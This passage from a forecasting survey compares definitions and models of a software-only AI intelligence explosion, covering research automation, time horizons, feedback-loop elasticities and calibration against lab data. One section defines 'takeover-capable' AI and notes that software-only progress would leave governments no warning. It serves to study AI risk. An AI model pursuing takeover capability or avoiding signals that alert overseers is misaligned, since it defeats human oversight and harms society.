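That last answer is the closest to Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent, which also assumes full automation. The unconditional 20 per cent isn't comparable, because it accounts for the chance that full automation doesn't come in time. METR's question also covers progress from hardware, so faster chip purchases could produce a "yes" without a software explosion. There were 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by orders of magnitude, and METR itself calls the results only suggestive.

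### Whether AI could take over before it builds more chips

Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, prefer to ask whether a leading developer could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI has raised the production of computing power more than ten times above the existing trend. They call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25 per cent chance of taking over, alone or with human allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI.

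They chose chip production as the dividing line because building new chip factories is slow and public. A developer that needed new factories would have to sell its AI's labour to firms such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. Governments would then see that AI was transforming the economy, and ASML and the Netherlands would gain some influence over what happened next. If software alone is enough, there may be no such warning or influence.

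Greenblatt and Mallen see about a 75 per cent chance that takeover-capable AI is feasible without such an expansion, if AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040. They see about a 60 per cent chance that it actually happens this way.

A self-sustaining software explosion is not necessary for this outcome and may not be sufficient. Automation might give research a single large boost that fades but still carries AI past the threshold. AI might also pass it because a new algorithm opens up a run of easy gains, or because a developer buys up existing chips that now go to other uses. An explosion with r barely above 1 might be too slow to reach the threshold first. Greenblatt separately puts the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at about 50 per cent. He requires effective compute to rise more than 500-fold above its trend, which is roughly five years' worth of algorithmic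 progress.

The outcome test's weakness is that its threshold depends on how vulnerable society is, which nobody can measure from data about software. One reader objected that present-day AI might already qualify, because any company with a guaranteed monopoly on powerful AI would have an enormous advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the notion was problematic but thought the reader's alternatives were worse.

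### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures an explosion by how long AI takes to get from one milestone to the next. It first did this in 2025 in the *Takeoff Forecast*, published with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The *Takeoff Forecast* gave each milestone a "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI at that level speeds up research. The multiplier was 25 for an AI as good as the best human researchers, 250 for one vastly better at research, and 2,000 for one far better than people at everything. The forecasters guessed that people without AI help would need 19 years to get from the first of these systems to the second. At 25 times that pace, it would take about nine months, and less because the multiplier rises along the way.

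The group has since replaced that version. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the multiplier has become "AI R&D uplift", and the milestones are:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all of a company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all of its researchers, including the best |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and its median researcher |
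| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

To get from the first milestone to the second, AI has to acquire what the group calls "research taste", the judgment to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of computing power to run them. Better judgment gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up research when the supply of computing power is fixed.

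The group calls its condition for acceleration without more computing power a "taste-only singularity". It occurs if, after full automation, improvements in research judgment alone make each doubling of uplift quicker than the last. If each doubling of software doubles the value of an experiment m times, then in the growth equation the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(m−β). That rate rises only if m is above β, meaning that judgment improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

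With the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the median case in the December 2025 version failed this condition because each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings sped up in 38 per cent of simulations. The group had little direct evidence on how fast AI's judgment improves, so it relied on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Benchmarks of research judgment such as *TasteVal* are therefore directly relevant to this model, although they would do little to narrow the estimate of r.

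Only the taste-only condition isolates software progress. The full model also includes growth in computing power, so its forecasts of the time between milestones aren't forecasts of a software-only explosion. Lifland's overall estimate was a 30 per cent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three.

The model's complexity makes it hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters. One of them, which governs whether growth in AI's time horizon speeds up, could alone move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They also accounted for the time needed to retrain models, which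 makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They took this to imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which had less than a 4 per cent chance under even their most aggressive forecast. When they kept only the simulations that matched this acceleration, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to show a smaller acceleration in May 2026. A simpler extrapolation of research judgment gave July or September 2027. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before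 2028.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the step between those two forecasts. In the model, getting from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything takes only more AI research. Sceptics argue that it also takes data from other fields, which faster research inside an AI company may not supply. METR's estimate concerns only the automation of AI research, so it can't settle that disagreement. The same objection applies to Davidson and Houlden's unit, which measures software by its value to AI research. Ten years of progress on that scale would bring ten years of progress in medicine or engineering only if ability carries over from one field to another.

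## Defining it by the automation of research tasks

In the model that Tadepalli published in October 2026, a software-only intelligence explosion occurs if AI progress keeps raising its own growth rate while the number of human researchers and the stock of inference compute stay the same. The acceleration must last, so a growth rate that rises for a while and then levels off doesn't count. The definition doesn't require AI to take over all of AI research.

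The speed at which AI takes over research tasks, which has no direct bearing on r, is half of the question under this definition.

### Students and a leading researcher

The growth equation describes research effort with a single number, R, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

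Forethought redefines the unit of software to meet this objection. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and asks which of them AI can do at all. Running more copies of a model doesn't help with a task the model can't do.

### A range of tasks

In the model, AI research is a continuous range of tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α (alpha), which Tadepalli calls capability. Efficiency, ν (nu), is the amount of work that one unit of inference compute does on the tasks within AI's reach. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of inference compute gives the effective AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents. Capability and efficiency both rise with the level of AI technology, A:

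α = 1 − A^(−μ)

ν = c · A^η

A 1 per cent rise in A cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent and raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent. The constant c sets the units. Because A^(−μ) never reaches zero, AI never does all the tasks.

A company needs all the research tasks done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is zero, research moves only as fast as its most neglected task. This bottleneck weakens as σ gets closer to 1. Tadepalli's baseline value for σ is 0.61.

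If the company divides its people and chips between tasks as well as possible, the model gives these levels of research output, as multiples of what its people could do alone:

| AI labour, relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times | 5.5 | 68 | 100 |
| 999 times | 5.8 | 207 | 958 |

Each column shows the effect of improving efficiency alone. If AI can do half the tasks, raising AI labour from 9 to 999 times the human workforce lifts output from 4.2 to 5.8. Even unlimited AI labour would lift it only to 5.9, because people still have to do the other half and there are too few of them. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't improve come to determine the overall pace.

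Each row shows what happens when only capability improves. With AI labour at nine times the human workforce, output rises to 10 when AI can do 90 per cent of tasks. It rises no further if AI learns more tasks, because the company only spreads the same chips over more of them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because only they can add automated researchers when the stock of chips is fixed. Without new researchers, progress eventually slows as new ideas become harder to find, as it does in Jones's model.

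Research output therefore has two upper limits. One is the total supply of labour, human and artificial, which grows with efficiency. The other is the most that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour, which is the human workforce divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). In the long run, output follows whichever limit grows more slowly. For progress to accelerate, even the slower one must outpace the rising difficulty of ideas, β, after allowing for duplicated work, λ:

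- efficiency condition: λ · η > β
- capability condition: λ · μ > (1 − σ) · β

Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives two returns, and both must be above 1. Efficiency returns are Forethought's r, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the human limit on research doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They have no counterpart in the r test, which assumes that AI can already do every task.

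### Putting numbers on the two returns

Nobody can observe λ, β, μ or η directly, so Tadepalli assumes that AI technology grew at a steady rate over some past period. Under that assumption, growth in research effort exactly offset the rising difficulty of ideas, and each return equals a ratio of growth rates. The rates below are continuous annual rates, so 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
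|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research effort | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail of the task-length distribution, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Efficiency returns are 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the acceleration. The 0.92 pools four estimates that differ widely, and the 0.86 comes from staff growth at leading AI companies.

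Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He can then calculate how much a longer horizon raises the automated share, if he knows how researchers' working hours divide between short and long tasks.

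To estimate that division, he uses the 96 tasks in METR's suite whose lengths were measured from successful attempts by skilled people. Three-quarters of them take less than 1.3 hours, but tasks longer than four hours account for 74 per cent of the total time. Above four hours he fits a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks beyond a given length falls by the same factor each time the length doubles. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 per cent of the work that was still human-only. If people had to do half the work at first, their share would fall to 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two.

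The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a rate of 1.93. Part of that came from larger training runs, which a software-only test must exclude, so Tadepalli keeps 46 per cent of it. The calculation is then:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

Tadepalli's result is 3.45, and the rounded inputs here give 3.47. Each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the human limit on research about elevenfold. Actual research rises by less because AI labour has to grow before a company can benefit from the higher limit.

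Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of Tadepalli's estimate. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The remaining share fell from 99 to 74 per cent, a rate of 0.70 a year, compared with the 2.53 that Tadepalli's method implies before the discount for training compute. Using 0.70 and still attributing 46 per cent of it to software gives capability returns of 0.96, just below the threshold. AI may be able to do more than Anthropic lets it do with so little supervision, and the figures cover only five months at one company. Even so, the gap suggests that time horizons may overstate how quickly AI is taking over research.

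### The simulations

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Return | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of draws, which count as explosions. In another 37 per cent, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws, a result that doesn't depend on whether either is above 1.

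Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent "is not the probability" of an explosion. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, so widening the range for one badly measured input could change the percentage without anybody learning anything new about AI.

The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurs in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost no uncertainty. Under this definition, figures on how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run are therefore far more useful than another time-horizon measurement from METR,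 as long as time horizons track the automation of research.

Passing the test can also mean very little acceleration. At the baseline, the lower return is 1.07, so in the long run each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate of AI technology by about 5 per cent. The growth rate would take about fourteen such doublings to double. A regulator who could lower efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would prevent the baseline explosion.

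### Whether time horizons measure research automation

Tadepalli needs the growth rate of time horizons, not their exact level, and that rate has held up under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to account for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could make the trend itself wrong.

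Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the trend since 2023 includes this easier range. Using METR's slower trend for 2019 to 2025 instead, a doubling every 196 days, would lower the estimate of capability returns to about 2.3.

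The Pareto tail has weaker support than the trend. Only 15 of the 96 tasks are longer than four hours, and none of the measured lengths exceeds 18.5 hours. METR's suite contains 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but only five have measured human times. Tadepalli's k falls from 1.31 to 0.52 if the tail starts at one hour instead of four. METR also chose these tasks to test AI, so their mix of lengths may not match the mix in a research company. In Tadepalli's comparison, programming jobs from open-source projects give a k of 1.87 and tasks from 44 occupations give 1.34, but neither set represents AI research.

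Nobody has measured σ for AI research tasks either. The baseline comes from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, and the evidence behind such models concerns how easily capital replaces labour. With the other inputs at their baselines, capability returns depend on k and σ as follows:

| k | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1.31 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 1.87 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 11.4 |

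The capability condition fails only when the lowest k is combined with no substitution. It can therefore hold despite large errors in these two inputs, provided that a task's length is what makes it hard for AI.

That proviso became harder to check during 2026, because the leading models were getting too capable for METR's tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discussed its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times were guesses.

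METR responded in November with a new set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

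Designing an evaluation is an ordinary part of AI research, so this result bears on Tadepalli's assumption that a single scale of difficulty covers every task. Models that can finish a day's programming but can't design one useful test are failing for some reason other than the length of the task. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work. GovAI acknowledges that researchers have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

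If judgment of this kind makes up a tenth of AI research and AI never acquires it, there would be no explosion on Tadepalli's definition, because the human limit on research would stop rising. But if σ is 0.61, that limit would be 366 times what people could achieve alone, so progress could still speed up enormously before reaching it. If σ is zero, the limit would be only 10 times what people could achieve alone. Whether tasks that AI can't do would make AI research slow, or only keep it from being explosive, therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured.

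### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli assumes that μ and η stay constant forever, although fixed hardware limits efficiency. His definition concerns what happens as technology improves without end, so if it is taken literally, any such limit would rule out an explosion. The conditions make more sense as a description of the period before progress gets close to the limit.

Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so his results apply to a company that never runs short of computing power for training or experiments. He describes his work as a theory of what AI labour can contribute to an explosion.

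In Tadepalli's model, an AI that chooses experiments far better than any person counts as more efficient at that task, not as more capable. Many copies of an AI with ordinary judgment can therefore equal one with superb judgment, as long as both can do the task at all. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. However, it means that his model leaves out the AI Futures Project's route to an explosion through superhuman research taste. He also considers the model unsuited to a world where AI research is fully automated, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

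### Apples within reach

Tadepalli's model makes AI labour scarce, since the chips can run only so much of it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make the opposite assumption: AI labour is plentiful, but it can reach only certain ideas. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though they pick slowly. AI agents pick quickly, but only up to a certain height, h. The share of apples left on the tree is:

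h · e^(−a−b) + (1 − h) · e^(−a)

Here, a is human effort and b is AI effort, each multiplied by its picking speed. Human effort reduces both terms, but AI effort reduces only the first.

If agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples, they will eventually pick all of those and leave 40 per cent, however many agents the company runs. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, agents can reduce what remains from 50 to 20 per cent of the original total. People then continue to pick the same percentage of the remaining apples for each unit of effort. A new generation of AI therefore produces a jump in progress rather than a permanently faster pace. In practice, frequent releases and AI's help to human researchers could make the jumps look like smooth growth.

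This complicates the use of time horizons as evidence. An agent might improve an algorithm as much as a week of human work on its first run and very little on its second, so two agents can't be counted as equivalent to two people. The measured horizon also depends on whether other agents have already worked on the same code. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

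Their evidence comes from well-studied programming problems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the code that trains a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11 per cent. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible, people invented Muon, a training method that cut the time by 21 per cent and that developers now use to train several large models. Two contributions made with AI saved about 1 per cent each. These results date from spring 2026 or earlier, so they are more useful for illustrating the pattern than for measuring AI's present limits, and both models imply that later systems will achieve more.

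Progress can still become self-sustaining in the apple-picking model. The apples that people and agents have picked so far determine how high the next generation of agents can reach. If enough unpicked apples lie just above the agents' current reach, each generation gains more than the last, even without human help. Cunningham and Shetty also state this condition in terms of time horizons, where each doubling must improve AI's research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. They offer this as a proof of concept and don't estimate whether the condition holds.

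Tadepalli objects that the apple-picking model ignores efficiency. If capability were the only condition, 85 per cent of his simulations would count as an intelligence explosion, compared with 49 per cent when efficiency is also required. Over a short period, however, Cunningham and Shetty's assumption may be better. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, GovAI's estimate of the automated workforce implies at least about a thousand AI researchers for every human one. At that ratio, raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 50 to 99 per cent would increase research output from about 6 to 958 times the human level, without any gain in efficiency. Tadepalli's definition excludes such a surge because it would eventually fade, but it could produce years' worth of progress first.

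## Defining it by the strength of the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) defines acceleration by how strongly one round of AI progress speeds up the next. The test is whether a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent when outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, are fixed. If it does, progress accelerates without any increase in those inputs. The test doesn't require a list of research tasks or an assumption of full automation. It applies only to the moment of measurement, so a company could pass it one year and fail it the next.

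### Feedback, automation and acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues separate four ideas that writers on AI often run together:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's output today becomes one of its inputs tomorrow |
| Automatability of research | AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs |
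| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

Feedback loops are common and don't always count as explosions. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, for example, which help engineers design better chips. Being able to automate research doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. Acceleration could also begin before AI can replace researchers, if it helps them enough.

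These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues list this forecast among the best evidence for acceleration, but by their own definitions it concerns only automatability.

They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a test, despite the paper's title, because researchers use the term for too many things. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost every technology in history. Clark and his Anthropic colleague Marina Favaro use it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, require a system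 to improve the mechanism that produces its improvements, as well as its ability to do tasks. An AI company could therefore have recursive self-improvement under one definition but not another, and neither would show whether progress was accelerating.

### Acceleration without infinity

The last two terms in the table describe the same cases in Forethought's model, but not in Ord's A · log(A) example, where growth keeps accelerating and never becomes infinite.

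AI development also happens in rounds, because a company has to build a better model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time". He proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite period unless generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that period.

Suppose each round adds the square of the current level of software. Starting from 1, software goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If every round takes three months, software improves about 1,800-fold in the first year and keeps accelerating, but it never becomes infinite. If the same growth happens continuously instead of in rounds, software reaches infinity after three months.

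GovAI reports that training runs can now take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense is therefore probably impossible, even if AI progress becomes extraordinarily fast. Cunningham and colleagues try to test for self-sustaining acceleration.

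### Arrows and elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as diagrams, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first helps to produce the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes. To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. If there are several loops, they add their strengths. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1, stays exponential at exactly 1 and slows below 1.

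The simplest diagram represents Jones's growth equation. In its only feedback loop, the current level of algorithms affects the pace of new improvements with an elasticity of 1 − β. This elasticity is below 1 because ideas get harder to find.

The next model adds AI capabilities. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the "core feedback loop". The condition for acceleration becomes:

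direct effect of algorithms on research + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capabilities speeds up research by 0.3 per cent. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and adding the direct effect gives a total of 1.1. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency therefore raises its growth rate by about 7 per cent. If a 1 per cent rise in capabilities sped up research by 0.2 per cent instead, the total would be 0.9, and each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 7 per cent.

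Bottlenecks weaken the feedback loop. If experiments need more chips than a company has, a more capable model speeds up research by less than it otherwise would. A shortage of human researchers, inference compute or good data could have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues don't need a theory of how people, AI and chips combine, because the elasticity they use already reflects the bottlenecks that exist at the time. Tadepalli, by contrast, has to assume a value for σ, the elasticity of substitution. The disadvantage of Cunningham and colleagues' approach is that an elasticity measured today doesn't show whether a new bottleneck will appear later.

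To use historical data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, automated researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the r of earlier sections. Forethought's test is a special case in which AI does all the research and doubling software doubles the research effort. The last two terms then multiply to 1, so the condition becomes r > 1. As long as people and experiments still limit research, doubling software will usually less than double the research effort, so r has to be higher to meet the condition.

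### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the **return to research** at 1 because they take algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year. The efficiency figure is a 2024 estimate that other researchers dispute. Staff numbers and computing power at the leading companies have both grown about threefold a year, so the weight given to each hardly affects the result. Their calculation leaves out the recent surge in automated research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this were counted, research effort would have grown faster and the return would be lower, unless algorithmic progress had also sped up.

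Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the **response of capabilities to algorithms** is 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They base this on how much the score rises with the computing power used to train a model, assuming that better algorithms act like extra training compute. That assumption may be wrong if some methods work only at large scale.

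The unknown is how much research effort rises as capabilities improve. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives a threshold of about 0.15, so acceleration sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

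At the threshold, a gain of 15 per cent per point, compounded over 4.5 points, doubles research effort. When the return to research is 1, research effort must double each time software doubles just to keep the growth rate constant.

To compare this threshold with experience, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the April 2026 report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, just over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to report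 a nearly twelvefold gain.

The comparison is rough because the survey and the 16 points concern different models. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is "very likely to be an overestimate". The figure comes from staff judging their own productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Human labour is also only part of research effort, so quadrupling staff productivity doesn't quadruple the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain for staff raises the total by only about 60 per cent.

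The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. The gains per point here are continuous rates:

| Assumed gain over the 16 points | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort quadruples, at a steady rate | 9% | 0.56 |
| Research effort doubles, at a steady rate | 4% | 0.28 |
| Staff become four times as productive but supply a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
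| Research effort quadruples, with all the gain in the last 8 points | 17% | 1.13 |

The last row is above the threshold because an average over 16 points can hide a stronger response at the end. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise as AI improves, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Slightly improving a model that can barely write a sentence doesn't help a researcher, but an equal gain in a model that already runs experiments could save days of work.

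The result is less current than its September date suggests, because the productivity survey dates from April. The share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with little supervision has risen, and much of that rise probably came after April. GovAI, relying on a July version of the same paper, writes that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are "likely approaching" it. The calibration is evidence that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and spring 2026, but it can't show whether the loop has since become strong enough.

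METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but this doesn't settle the question either, because progress can double in speed while the loop's strength is still below 1. The faster pace would then fade unless something else sustained it. To apply the test, researchers need evidence of how much each further gain in capabilities adds to research.

### Measuring the loop from spending

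Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing number. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input shows how much research depends on that input. The response of research effort to capabilities then equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by γ (gamma), which compares the effect of having better AI researchers with the effect of having more of them. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

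At the upper value, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold of 0.15, and at the lower value even the entire budget would not quite be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase implies that AI coding used at most 1 per cent of its research compute in early 2026, since the share can't now exceed 100 per cent.

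This makes the survey's conclusion look more secure, but the estimate of γ is weak. It combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and some of the evidence dates from 2023. It also depends on better AI always being able to substitute for more AI at the same rate, which isn't true if a new model can do research that no number of old ones could.

The main calibration also leaves out the loop at the centre of Forethought's model, in which cheaper AI means more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in an appendix and show that it could push the total above 1 when the core loop alone does not. They think it is currently weak, because METR found that agents soon ran out of improvements in the contest to train a GPT-2-level model quickly. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents found their first gains cheaply,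 but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on one well-studied problem, so they are little evidence about AI research in general.

Under this definition, the most important evidence is information that AI companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They would also like experiments that give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Because these would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

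### Acceleration in narrow abilities

The core loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with that work, from "broad" capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress includes only the narrow capabilities.

Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if improvements in algorithms keep carrying over to them. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of that efficiency by 15 per cent. If each doubling also reduces the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities by 19 per cent, broad capabilities grow about 7 per cent more slowly after every doubling. People outside the AI company then see progress slowing down, even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

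The difference probably lies in how easily an AI system can check its work. GovAI expects advances in fields such as biology to depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration could extend beyond AI research to mathematics, games, programming and perhaps parts of computational chemistry, because computers can check results in all of these fields.

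They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but that it could lead to broad acceleration. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could help it in fields where there is little data.

The calibration can't distinguish these cases because the ECI combines many benchmarks into one score. If AI's research ability grew faster than the ECI, each ECI point would appear to produce a larger gain in research. The loop could then pass the test while abilities outside software and mathematics improved much more slowly.

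### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up one part of AI development and leave another almost untouched. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second:

| Improvement in the second process | Total computing power needed | Overall gain in efficiency | Effect of a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
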